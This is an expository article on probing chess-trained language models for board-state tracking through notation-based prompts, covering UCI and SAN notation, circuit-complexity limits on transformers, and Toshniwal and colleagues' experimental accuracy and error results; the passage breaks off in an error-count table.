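# Reading a language model's world state through notation and prompts, without trained classifiers

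## Chess moves as text and the board behind them

A language model is a program that predicts text. Most text describes a situation without stating every fact about it. If a character in a novel locks a letter in a desk and catches a train, the letter is still in the desk a hundred pages later unless something has happened to it. The facts that a text implies at a given point are its *world state*, and *state tracking* means working out the current world state from the events that led to it. How well a language model does this on ordinary prose is hard to measure, because nobody has a complete and agreed list of what a novel implies at each sentence.

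Chess players record their games as text, with one short code per move, and anyone who knows the rules can replay the record to recover the exact position after any move. A language model trained on game records receives only the moves, never the board. *Prompt readout* tests whether the model tracks the board anyway. A researcher gives the model the first part of a game followed by half of a move, and treats its prediction for the other half as an answer about the position. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues introduced the method for chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021).

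### Next-token prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and predicts again.

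Strictly, the units are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. In English a token is often a whole word, but in other languages it tends to be smaller. For example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is 27 tokens.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the goal is to maximize the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Nothing in that sum refers to meaning or to a world outside the text, so if the model learns anything about such a world, it is because doing so helps predict the next token.

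The same mechanism lets a model answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin use a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with the marker "A:". A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next word, since its training text contains many questions followed by answers. A chess prompt works the same way, with an unfinished move in place of the question.

Toshniwal and colleagues built a 77-token vocabulary for chess. It contains the 64 squares, six piece letters that only some of their training texts use, four symbols for the piece a pawn becomes when it reaches the far side of the board, and three symbols for the start of a game, its end, and padding. The opening moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 become the six tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, and f3, with no token separating one move from the next.

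The network therefore receives each square name as one entry in a list. A human reader can tell from the letters and digits that f1 and g2 touch at a corner, but the tokens do not encode this geometry, and the training text does not state how a bishop moves or where the pieces start. The researchers used the architecture of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but not its learned parameters. They trained their models *from scratch*, meaning from random initial parameters, on move sequences alone. If a model trained this way behaves as though it has a board, it can have learned that board only from the moves, whereas a general-purpose model's training text may have included chess primers and printed diagrams.

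### Why chess suits the question

Every game of standard chess starts from the same position, and each move changes the board in exactly one way, with no chance or hidden information. A short program can therefore compute the true state at any point in a game. Toshniwal and colleagues used an existing program, the python-chess library, for every step that needed chess knowledge.

Because the true board state is known, a researcher can grade a prediction more finely than by comparing it with the next move in the game record. If the model predicts a move the player did not choose, a program can still check whether the move is legal and, if not, classify the error by cause. A researcher can also ask about a piece the player did not move, because the rules determine where it could have gone. Fill-in-the-blank tests on ordinary language, by contrast, often need people to select the items and usually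 accept only one exact answer.

Producing a legal move is demanding for a model that receives only moves. It has to infer whose turn it is and where every piece stands, then choose a piece that can move and a square that piece can reach. The text omits much of this information. When a knight on f3 captures a pawn on e5, the notation used for training records the move as f3e5, just as it would if e5 were empty. Castling moves both the king and a rook, but when White castles kingside, the text is e1g1, which omits the rook's move from h1 to f1.

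### One game in four formats

Toshniwal and colleagues explain their method using an opening of three moves by each side. White and then Black advance the pawn in front of their king two squares, and each then brings out a knight. White next advances the pawn in front of the queen two squares, and Black moves the pawn on the right-hand edge, as White sees the board, forward one square.

Each square is named by a letter and a number. The letters a to h label the columns from White's left to White's right, and the numbers 1 to 8 label the rows from White's side to Black's. White now has pawns on d4 and e4 and a knight on f3. Black has a pawn on e5, a knight on c6 and a pawn on h6. All the other pieces are on their starting squares, including White's king on e1, bishop on f1 and pawn on g2, and neither player has captured anything. The square g1 is empty because the knight has left it. It is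 White's turn. In the actual game, White moved the bishop from f1 to b5, along the diagonal that the first pawn move had opened.

| Format | The example |
|---|---|
| UCI | `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5` |
| SAN | `e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 Bb5` |
| PGN, move text only | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 4. Bb5 *` |
| FEN, before the bishop moves | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4` |
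| FEN, after the bishop moves | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 1 4` |

Chess players read and write moves in standard algebraic notation, or *SAN*. A move consists of a piece letter and the square of arrival, so Bb5 means that a bishop goes to b5. The letters are K, Q, R, B and N for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a pawn move has no piece letter. An "x" marks a capture and "+" a check, which is an attack on the king. If two identical pieces could go to the same square, the writer adds the column or row of the one that moves. With knights on g1 and e1, for example, the move to f3 is Ngf3 or Nef3. FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, part of the international chess federation's rules, also allows a longer form that includes the square of departure, such as Bf1b5 for the bishop move above.

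*UCI notation* gives a move's starting and ending squares without the piece letter, as in f1b5. When a pawn reaches the last row, the move gets an extra letter for the new piece, as in e7e8q for a queen. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* describes the protocol, which he designed with Rudolf Huber so that a program that displays the board can exchange commands with an engine, the program that calculates moves. The protocol can omit the piece letter because the engine keeps a board in memory, updates it with each move it receives, and can look up which piece is on f1. A language model trained on the same strings has no such board unless training produces something that serves the same purpose.

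*PGN*, Portable Game Notation, is a file format for whole games. Chess enthusiasts on an internet newsgroup drew up the standard, rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A PGN file opens with labeled lines for details such as the event, date and players' names, then gives the moves in SAN with move numbers. The asterisk at the end of the example means that the game is unfinished or its result is unknown. The standard bars illegal moves from the move text, so a model trained on such records has examples of only legal moves.

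Unlike the other notations, *FEN* (Forsyth-Edwards Notation) describes a position without the moves that led to it. It has six fields separated by spaces, as set out on rec.games.chess. The longest field lists the pieces row by row from Black's side, with uppercase letters for White, lowercase letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. In the example, `r1bqkbnr` is Black's back row with a gap where the knight on b8 used to be. The "w" means White is to move.

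`KQkq` means that both players may still castle on either side if the other conditions for castling are met. A player who moves the king loses this right permanently, even if the king returns to its original square. Two boards that look identical can therefore differ in state, and only the game's history distinguishes them.

The hyphen marks an empty *en passant* field. *En passant* is a pawn capture available for one turn after an enemy pawn advances two squares. Black's last move advanced a pawn only one square, but one move earlier, after d2d4, the field would have held d3, the square the pawn passed over. The last two fields are counters. The 0 is the number of turns since the last capture or pawn move, counting each player's move as one turn, and is used in a rule on draws. The 4 is the number of the coming move.

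The world state of a chess game consists of the piece placement, whose turn it is, castling rights and whether an en passant capture is available. The UCI line in the table lists only the moves, but a reader can work out the full state from them.

### Two ways of finding out what a model has tracked

A researcher can look for the state inside the model. While a network processes a prompt, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *classifier probe* is a small, separate model trained to predict some property of the state from these activations. Lecture slides for Stanford CS224N (2025), a university course on language processing, describe the method as training supervised classifiers on internal representations and evaluating their accuracy.

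For chess, the researcher runs the language model over many games and saves its activations. A chess program supplies the correct labels, such as whether e4 is empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece (six white, six black) stands there. The researcher then trains a classifier on some of the games and tests it on others. If it does well on those, the activations contain information about e4 that the classifier can extract.

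In 2021, the usual approach was to train a classifier to read a model's world state. Toshniwal and colleagues objected that each property needs its own training run and that the classifier's complexity can affect the conclusions. Earlier work on chess language models, from 2020, had examined how well the models played, not what they tracked about the board. UCI notation offered a way to study this tracking without a classifier.

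In prompt readout the researcher leaves the activations alone and uses the prediction that the model makes anyway. The prompt consists of a game prefix and one more token, the *query token*, which fixes what the question is about. In UCI notation the query token can be a starting square:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

When the prompt ends with f1, the next token has to be the square that the piece on f1 moves to. This is ordinary input for the model, because every move in UCI notation gives the starting square and then the destination. The researcher takes the most probable next token and checks whether the rules allow a move to that square. Here the bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Any of these answers is consistent with the model having tracked the relevant part of the board, even if the player chose a different square.

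Two wrong answers are more informative. If the model predicts g1, it may have failed to track which type of piece is on f1. The square is empty and adjacent to f1, so a rook, queen or king could move there, but a bishop moves only diagonally. If the model predicts g2, which is on the bishop's diagonal, it has probably failed to account for the white pawn there. Both f1g1 and f1g2 are valid notation and ordinary moves in other games, the first when a rook is on f1 and the second once the pawn has left g2, so only the position makes them illegal here.

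The prefix also helps less than it appears to, because neither f1 nor g2 occurs in its twelve tokens. To rule out g1 and g2, the model must have learned from other games which pieces start on those squares and detected that no move has since changed this.

A single answer, right or wrong, is still weak evidence of whether a model tracks the board. A model that has the bishop in the right place but a poor grasp of how bishops move could also answer g1, which is why Toshniwal and colleagues write only that such an error "may indicate" a failure to recognize the piece. A model could also answer correctly without tracking the board, just by learning that b5 often follows f1. The move f1b5 is so common early in a game that an engine lists it first in Meyer-Kahlen's sample session, after only e2e4 e7e5. A real test therefore needs many prompts, from positions where the usual continuation is illegal.

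The choice of notation determines whether a researcher can prompt a model about one particular piece. In standard algebraic notation (SAN), a prompt ending in "B" could refer to the bishop on c1 or the one on f1.

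## Theory of what a notation lets a prompt ask

### Prompt readout as a formula

Let h be the game prefix, q the query token and y a candidate for the next token. A prompt readout consists of the probabilities

p(y | h, q),

one for each y in the vocabulary, where the bar means "given". In the running example, h is the six moves from e2e4 to h7h6, q is f1, and y can be any of the 77 tokens. To grade the readout, a chess program computes the set of correct answers, A(h, q). It contains every y for which q followed by y is a legal move, or the start of one, in the position after h. For f1 the set is {e2, d3, c4, b5, a6}.

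Toshniwal and colleagues use two scores based on this set. *Legal-move accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the most probable y belongs to A. *R-precision* is the share of the model's R most probable tokens that belong to A, where R is the number of members in A. Suppose a model's top five tokens after f1 were b5, c4, d3, g1 and e2. The first is legal, so the prompt counts as correct for legal-move accuracy, but its R-precision is 4/5 because g1 is illegal.

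The lower-ranked answers matter because a model's top answer can be legal even when the model has the board wrong. In this position, a queen on f1 could move to any of the bishop's five squares, including b5, or to g1. A model that mistook the bishop for a queen could therefore score perfectly on legal-move accuracy, and only the probability it gave to g1 would reveal the mistake.

A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. Imagine an ideal reader who assigns a probability b(s | h, q) to each possible position s and who, in each position, favors some destinations over others with probabilities π(y | s, q). This reader's predictions would be

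p(y | h, q) = Σₛ b(s | h, q) · π(y | s, q).

A language model may not work this way inside, but the formula separates two sources of error. The moves of a chess game determine the position exactly, so a perfect tracker would put all of b on a single s. A model can be wrong in b, by having the wrong board, or in π, by having the right board but a poor model of how pieces move. A readout shows only the sum, not b and π separately. π also includes preferences about good play, so a model trained on human games will give little probability to a legal move that people rarely choose, which lowers its R-precision even if its board is perfect.

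The query token also appears in b. In the training games, the first half of a move always names a square with a movable piece on it, so the token f1 is evidence that White has such a piece there. A model that had wrongly represented f1 as empty could correct the error after reading the query. To find out whether the model represented a piece on f1 before the query, a researcher would have to look at p(f1 | h), the probability that the next move starts from f1. That probability is hard to interpret by itself, because a low value could mean that the model represents f1 as empty or that a bishop move looks weak.

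### Which questions each notation allows

A language model predicts from left to right, so the order in which a notation writes the parts of a move decides which conditional probabilities the model outputs. The two notations split the probability of the same bishop move differently:

UCI: p(f1b5 | h) = p(f1 | h) · p(b5 | h, f1)

SAN: p(Bb5 | h) = p(B | h) · p(b5 | h, B)

The last factor in each line is a prompt readout. In UCI, the question is "where can the piece on f1 go?", and in SAN, it is "where can some bishop go?"

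Neither notation lets a researcher directly ask the reverse question, "which piece can go to b5?", because both write the destination last. A notation that wrote the move as b5f1 would allow it. With a UCI model, a researcher could still work out the answer by Bayes' rule. For each starting square x, the probability that a move ending on b5 began on x is proportional to p(x | h) · p(b5 | h, x). This takes one prompt per starting square, up to 64 in all, and the result depends on p(x | h), the probability the model assigns to moving the piece on x.

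The table shows what a researcher could ask after the same six moves, with White to play. We assume that a SAN model receives piece letters, column letters, capture marks and squares as separate tokens.

| Notation | Prompt ends with | Question | Legal continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | `f1` | Where can the piece on f1 go? | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| UCI | `f3` | Where can the piece on f3 go? | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
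| UCI | `h7h6` (no query token) | From which squares can White move? | 13 squares |
| SAN | `B` | Where can some bishop go? | from f1: e2, d3, c4, b5, a6; from c1: d2, e3, f4, g5, xh6 |
| SAN | `N` | Where can some knight go? | a3, c3, bd2, fd2, g1, h4, g5, xe5 |
| SAN | `Nx` | What can a knight capture? | e5 |
| SAN | `Nb` | Where can the knight on column b go, if another knight could go there too? | d2 |

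In SAN, the prompt "B" has ten legal continuations, spread across two bishops. A model that had lost track of the f1 bishop could still pass by answering g5, a legal move for the c1 bishop. Toshniwal and colleagues rejected SAN because a researcher cannot use such a prompt to ask about one particular piece.

The prompt is more ambiguous than the answer. A complete SAN move always identifies one piece to a reader who knows the position. Here the bishops stand on squares of different colors and can never reach the same square, so the answer g5 must refer to the c1 bishop. A researcher could sort the model's answers by square color and study each bishop separately. But if the model assigns nearly all the probability to the f1 bishop's moves, the c1 bishop's squares will share a tiny amount, and the top answer will almost never be one of them. With UCI, the researcher can ask about the c1 bishop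 directly by ending the prompt with c1.

SAN can specify a particular knight or rook only when another piece of the same type can reach the same square. After "Nb" the only legal continuation is d2. The knight on b1 can also go to a3 and c3, but no other knight can reach those squares, so players write Na3 and Nc3 without the extra letter. A model that always answered d2 would show that it had learned when the letter appears, but not whether it knew the knight's other moves.

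The longer form that FIDE permits, Bf1b5, solves the problem of direction, because a prompt ending in "Bf1" refers to one bishop. But the prompt also gives the piece type, so it can no longer test whether the model has tracked it. In UCI, the answer g1 suggests that the model has the wrong piece on f1. Here it would suggest only that the model has not learned how bishops move.

UCI prompts also can't ask about every piece. Three of White's 16 pieces, the rook on a1 and the pawns on e4 and f2, have no legal move in this position, so a prompt that ends with one of their squares has no correct answer. A prompt that ends with a black piece's square has no correct answer either, because it is White's turn. To ask about the black knight on c6, a researcher can first add a white move to the prefix. After f1b5, a prompt that ends with c6 has five correct answers: a5, b4, b8, d4 and e7. The model's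 answer then applies to a position that differs from the original by the added move.

### What SAN records and UCI omits

SAN also changes the prefix, because each completed move contains information about the position at that point in the game. A model can read that information from the text without tracking anything. The comparison below follows from the rules of the two notations alone.

| Move | UCI | SAN | What the SAN text adds |
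|---|---|---|---|
| White's knight on f3 takes the pawn on e5 | `f3e5` | `Nxe5` | The moving piece is a knight, and e5 had an enemy piece on it |
| White's knight on b1 goes to d2 | `b1d2` | `Nbd2` | A second white knight could also have gone to d2 |
| White's knight on f3 goes to d2 | `f3d2` | `Nfd2` | The same fact, from the other knight's side |
| After White's bishop goes to b5, Black's bishop goes from f8 to b4 | `f8b4` | `Bb4+` | White's king is under attack |
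| White castles kingside, later in the game | `e1g1` | `O-O` | The king and a rook both moved |

To recognize the capture on e5, a UCI model has to infer that Black's first move put a pawn there and that the pawn has not moved or been captured since, whereas a SAN model gets an "x" in the move itself. The "x" means that the destination square was occupied, except when a pawn captures *en passant*.

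The plus sign that marks check provides more information. Black's bishop on b4 attacks White's king on e1 only because c3 and d2 are both empty, and d2 is empty only because White advanced its d-pawn two squares on the third move. To detect the check, a UCI model has to combine the bishop's new square, the king's square and the two empty squares between them, whereas the plus sign gives the result directly. It also narrows the next move to eight legal replies, because White must deal with the attack.

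The extra letter in Nbd2 gives information about a piece that did not move, the knight on f3. A model could use the letter to confirm the position of a piece that no recent move mentions.

Castling creates a different problem in UCI, because e1g1 can mean either that White castles kingside or that a rook or queen moves from e1 to g1. Telling them apart requires knowing which piece is on e1. If a model mistakes castling for a rook move, its record of the board will be wrong on several squares for the rest of the game. SAN writes O-O for castling and Rg1 for the rook move, so the two cannot be confused.

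Missing marks are informative too. If a SAN record has "Nc3" with no "x", no plus sign and no extra letter, then c3 was empty, the move did not give check, and no other knight could legally have gone there. If two of the player's knights were a knight's move from c3, the missing letter shows that one of them could not legally move there, possibly because of a *pin*, where moving a piece would expose its own king.

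*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of 3,500 chess questions for general-purpose models, uses UCI for a related reason. A UCI move is complete by itself, whereas the correct SAN text for a move depends on where other pieces stand. A program can therefore grade a UCI answer by exact string comparison, without consulting a board. But because SAN text depends on the position, it can carry facts about the board.

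That dependence also lets a researcher ask the model more questions. To write Nbd2 correctly, a model needs to know that the f3 knight can also reach d2. After the prefix and "Bb4", the probability of a plus sign indicates how likely the model considers it that the move attacks the king, and UCI has no token for this. SAN therefore includes more of the state in the prefix and also requires more of it in the output. Writing correct check marks is difficult, but a researcher cannot easily tell how much the model relied on earlier marks.

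### What makes unnamed pieces hard to track

A UCI record makes some facts about the board easy to recover, such as whether a square is empty. A square is occupied if its most recent mention was as the end of a move, and empty if it was as the start. A square that was never mentioned still has its original contents. The exceptions are the rook's move in castling and the pawn removed by an *en passant* capture.

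Finding out *which* piece is on the square takes longer. If a piece stands on d5 and the last move there was c3d5, the reader has to find the move that brought the piece to c3, which is b1c3, and then check what was on b1. If b1 has no earlier mention, the piece is the knight that began the game there. Each step depends on the previous one, and a piece that has moved twenty times can take twenty steps to identify.

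In SAN, the move Nd5 shows that the piece now on d5 is a knight, but a reader has to infer that it came from c3 and that c3 is now empty. UCI includes the starting square, which SAN usually omits, but not the type of piece.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the search for identities in UCI is hard in a precise sense. Their result uses *circuits*, a simple model of parallel computation. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes bits as input and outputs one bit, for example a 1 if all its inputs are 1. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

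TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length. The circuit for a thousand moves may be much wider than the circuit for ten, but its depth must stay within the same fixed limit. The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1 and so make these circuits good at counting.

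NC¹ allows deeper circuits than TC⁰, but each gate takes only two inputs. The depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a small tree of two-input gates can compute the same function as a threshold gate. No one knows whether NC¹ contains anything more.

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models, resembles a constant-depth circuit. It has a fixed number of layers, however long the game is, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that their arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. In a prompt readout, the answer is the next token, so the model cannot write down intermediate positions and work from those.

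### The problem of the five balls

To show that chess tracking is hard, Merrill and colleagues connect it to a simpler problem about rearranging objects. For example, five numbered balls start in places with matching numbers, and a text gives instructions to swap balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, then balls 4 and 2. The first swap puts ball 3 in place 1, and the second moves ball 5 there, where it stays. Only the second instruction mentions ball 5, but its effect depends on an earlier instruction about two other balls.

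Mathematicians call the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects S₅. The S₅ problem is to find the combined effect of any sequence of these rearrangements, however long.

Some tracking problems are much easier. If a text describes people flipping a light switch, a reader can count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even. The order of the flips doesn't matter, and threshold gates can count them at a fixed depth. Order does matter with the balls, because swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order.

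A problem in which order matters is not always hard in this sense. Some systems of rearrangements, called *solvable*, break down into layers in which order does not matter, so a circuit can handle each layer by counting. S₅ is not solvable, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that every non-solvable finite system of reversible changes gives an *NC¹-complete* problem. This means that the problem is in NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ translates into it by a much simpler computation. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) shows that solvable systems lead only to problems in ACC⁰, a smaller class whose constant-depth circuits count remainders.

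If a constant-depth circuit could solve an NC¹-complete problem, the translations would let constant-depth circuits solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the claim that they differ as widely believed but unproven, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still lists strong lower bounds against TC⁰ among the central open problems. AI systems have been quickly resolving long-open questions in this field. In a blog post of November 25, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports a run of such proofs, including the separation of the algebraic classes VP and VNP, but not that of TC⁰ and NC¹.

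### Swapping two chess pieces in twelve moves

The remaining step is to turn the five balls into chess pieces. Merrill and colleagues represent them with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. A white piece stands on a1, and the square next to it, b1, is empty.

Black moves first. The following twelve moves, six by each side, exchange the pieces on a8 and c8:

`a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1`

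White's moves only pass the time. The piece goes from a1 to b1 and back three times and ends where it began. Black's six moves do the work:

1. The rook moves down from a8 to a7.
2. The queen on c8 moves down two squares to c6, leaving c7 free.
3. The rook moves along its row from a7 to c7.
4. The queen moves along the row below from c6 to a6.
5. The rook moves up to c8.
6. The queen moves up from a6 to a8.

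The rook is now on c8 and the queen on a8. Every other piece is where it was, and it is Black's turn again, so another swap can follow.

Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so these twelve moves work whichever of the five pieces are on a8 and c8, and their UCI text is the same each time. Merrill and colleagues can therefore prepare a fixed string of moves for each possible swap. Any rearrangement of five objects is a series of swaps, so they can translate a sequence of rearrangements into chess by looking up each one in a table and writing out its string, without tracking where the pieces are.

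After the last move, the rook is on a8 exactly when the first object has returned to the first place. Any system that tracks every UCI game correctly can therefore solve the S₅ problem, so tracking chess in UCI is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. It is also no harder, because a chessboard has finitely many states, and circuits of logarithmic depth can track any system with finitely many states through a sequence of changes. This makes tracking chess in UCI NC¹-complete, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the board correctly in every game.

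The argument does not hold in SAN, where Black's first, third and fifth moves above would begin with R and the other three with Q. A reader could find the rook by looking up where Black's last rook move ended, without tracing any earlier moves. A translator would also have to know the answer before writing the question in SAN, because the correct letter for a move from a8 depends on which piece is there at the time.

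This explains a footnote in which Merrill and colleagues say that their result holds for source-target notation and that standard notation "may make state tracking easier". They do not prove the second claim. A different translation might work where one has failed, but SAN also has the separate problem of not stating the square a piece leaves. Merrill and colleagues find that wording has a similar effect in stories about people and objects. If a text says that Alice and Carl trade coins, without saying which coin each of them had, the tracking problem can be NC¹-complete. An earlier test of the same general kind, by Kim and Schuster, uses a format in which the problem is not NC¹-complete.

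### How far the result reaches into real games

The theorem concerns the worst case among sequences of any length. It has no direct consequence for games below a fixed length, because a circuit of fixed depth always exists for those, though it may be enormous. Toshniwal and colleagues discarded games of more than 150 moves, counting each player's move separately, and the games they kept average about 75. At twelve moves per swap, an average game would have room for six swaps and the longest for twelve, even if the five pieces were in place from the start.

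The custom starting board is the least important of the theorem's assumptions. Merrill and colleagues point out that players could reach their board in a standard game, so a fixed opening sequence could replace it. But Black would need to promote at least three pawns to get four queens, and no ordinary game looks like this. The draw rules matter more because the construction keeps repeating positions. In real chess, this allows a player to claim a draw, but the formal version of the problem leaves draws out.

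For games of up to 150 moves, a modest number of layers could be enough. A UCI move can be followed without knowing which piece is moving. For example, f1b5 means that whatever was on f1 is now on b5, and f1 is empty. Two consecutive moves can be combined into one instruction, so a network could merge neighboring moves in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. Eight rounds would cover 256 moves, though castling, promotion and *en passant* captures would need special treatment. Toshniwal and colleagues' main model has 12 layers, so the theorem does not rule out that it tracks every game in their data correctly. This argument does not show that training would lead a network to such a method.

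UCI doesn't name the piece that moves, but in ordinary games the shape of a move often reveals it. Only a knight can go from g1 to f3, and only a bishop or a queen can go from f1 to b5. A model could therefore get a piece's type right most of the time from its latest move, without following the piece back to its starting square. Merrill and colleagues' construction rules out this shortcut by using only straight moves by rooks and queens, which look the same in UCI. A model that does well on typical games may be relying on the shapes of moves.

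Experiments by Merrill and colleagues suggest that depth matters in practice as well, though they used abstract sequences of rearrangements and not chess. They trained networks to give the running result after each step and recorded how many layers a network needed to exceed 90% accuracy as the sequences got longer. The test used three systems with 60 elements each, so that the number of possible states was the same:

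- **A₅**, half of the rearrangements in S₅, which is not solvable and gives an NC¹-complete problem.
- **A₄ × ℤ₅**, in which order matters but which is solvable, so constant-depth circuits can handle it.
- **ℤ₆₀**, addition on a clock with 60 positions, in which order does not matter.

Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences in the first two systems. A recurrent neural network needed only one layer for all three. It updates a stored state after each token, so it performs more sequential steps on a longer text. The theorem predicts the transformers' result for A₅ but not for A₄ × ℤ₅, where it allows a constant-depth circuit. Either transformers cannot carry out everything that TC⁰ permits, or training fails to find a solution that exists. Order-dependent tracking can therefore be difficult for a transformer even where no proof shows that it must be.

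UCI makes prompt readout a fairer test than SAN, but also a harder one, because the prefix never names a piece. If a UCI model predicts legal bishop moves from f1, it must have inferred from the earlier moves that a bishop is there. But a UCI model that fails might have succeeded with a notation that named the pieces. In SAN, success is weaker evidence of tracking, since piece letters and capture marks may have supplied much of the answer, but failure is stronger evidence that the model isn't tracking the board.

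A researcher can reduce the conflict by treating the prefix and the query separately. Toshniwal and colleagues inserted piece letters before some of the moves in some models' training text, then at test time left the letters out of the prefix and used one only as the query token. A prompt ending in "N" then tests whether the model can name the square where a knight now stands, which is not possible with plain UCI or SAN. When the query is f1, a model trained on UCI alone has to determine both which piece is there and where it can move. The theory allows it to succeed on games of ordinary length but doesn't guarantee that it will.

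## Controlled experiments with models trained only on UCI moves

Only an experiment can settle whether training leads a transformer to track real games. Toshniwal and colleagues trained one network design on three amounts of chess data, then gave each model 2,000 prompts from games outside its training set. *Learning Chess Blindfolded* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, also reports counts of the illegal answers by cause, which the published version omits.

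### Models, games and prompts

The games come from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million games. The researchers removed duplicates and games with fewer than 10 or more than 150 moves, which left about 2.5 million. They drew 200,000 of these at random for training, and took two smaller training sets of 50,000 and 15,000 games from those 200,000. The three sets contain 15.0, 3.7 and 1.1 million moves. The test positions come from another 50,000 games.

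The network has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, all randomly initialized. It takes up to 512 tokens, enough for the longest game in the training set. Each model went through its training games up to ten times, and training stopped early if predictions on a separate set of games began to get worse. The largest run took less than a day on one consumer graphics card. These models' training games were in plain UCI, so the six piece letters in the 77-token vocabulary never appeared in them.

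Researchers usually score a language model by its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each move played. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely moves. On test games, perplexity per move fell from 23.6 with 15,000 training games to 11.6 with 50,000 and 7.7 with 200,000. Better tracking of the board could explain this improvement, but so could better knowledge of the rules or of the moves people like to play.

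To separate these, the researchers chose 1,000 positions, each reached after 51 to 100 moves. None of the move sequences leading to these positions appears in the training games, so a model cannot answer by recalling the game. For each position, they wrote two prompts. An *End-Actual* prompt ends with the starting square of the piece the player moved next. An *End-Other* prompt ends with the starting square of a different piece, chosen at random from those with a legal move. The researchers left out pawns, which have few possible moves.

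In the running example, White's next move was f1b5, so the End-Actual prompt ends with f1. An End-Other prompt could end with f3, where White has a knight that could also have moved.

Legal-move accuracy and R-precision, both defined earlier, apply to both kinds of prompt. End-Actual prompts also allow *exact-move accuracy*, the share of prompts for which the model's top answer is the square the player chose. This score does not apply to End-Other prompts because the player did not move the prompted piece.

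### How often the models answered legally

The table gives the scores of the plain UCI models, in percent.

| Training games | End-Actual, exact move | End-Actual, legal move | End-Actual, R-precision | End-Other, legal move | End-Other, R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 26.7 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 57.7 |
| 50,000 | 42.2 | 92.9 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 78.5 |
| 200,000 | 52.0 | 97.7 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 83.8 |

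Trained on 200,000 games, the model gave a legal destination for 977 of the 1,000 pieces that players moved and for 919 of the 1,000 others. Choosing a different 1,000 positions could shift the first figure by about one percentage point and the second by slightly less than two, which is too little to explain the gap between them.

Picking at random among the legal squares would match the player's move 19.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on the most data. Toshniwal and colleagues infer from the 19.6% that a prompt has roughly five legal answers on average. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because 19.6% is the mean of 1/R, where R is the number of legal answers to a prompt, and prompts with only one or two raise that mean a lot.

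Larger networks helped only when they had enough data. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers, scored 98.2% on End-Actual and 94.6% on End-Other after training on 200,000 games. After 15,000 games it scored 67.8% and 62.5%, below GPT-2 small, which Toshniwal and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A 16-layer network with the same width as GPT-2 small raised End-Other accuracy from 91.9% to 94.7% on the largest training set but barely changed End-Actual accuracy. The theory gives a reason to expect more layers to help with tracking, but adding layers also adds parameters, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

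### What the illegal answers reveal

When a model answers with an illegal square, a chess program can work out which condition the answer violates. Toshniwal and colleagues use four categories:

1. *Unreachable*: no piece of any type could make the move on any board. From f1, the answer b2 would be an example.
2. *Wrong piece movement*, which they call a syntax error: some other type of piece could make the move, but not the one on the square. For the bishop on f1, g1 is such an answer.
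3. *Blocked path*: the piece moves that way, but another piece prevents it. White's pawn on g2 rules out both g2 and h3, the square behind it.
4. *King left in check*: the move is otherwise possible, but the player's own king is under attack afterward.

The last type can occur if the example continues with f1b5 and f8b4. Black's bishop now attacks White's king. If the query is f3, the knight could normally capture the pawn on e5, but that would leave the king in check. The only legal answer is d2, where the knight blocks the attack.

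The next table counts the errors in each set of 1,000 prompts. The numbers for unreachable squares follow by subtraction from the accuracy scores.

| Prompts | Training games | Unreachable | Wrong piece movement | Blocked path | King left in check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | 15,000 | 4 | 168 | 48 | 40 | 260 |
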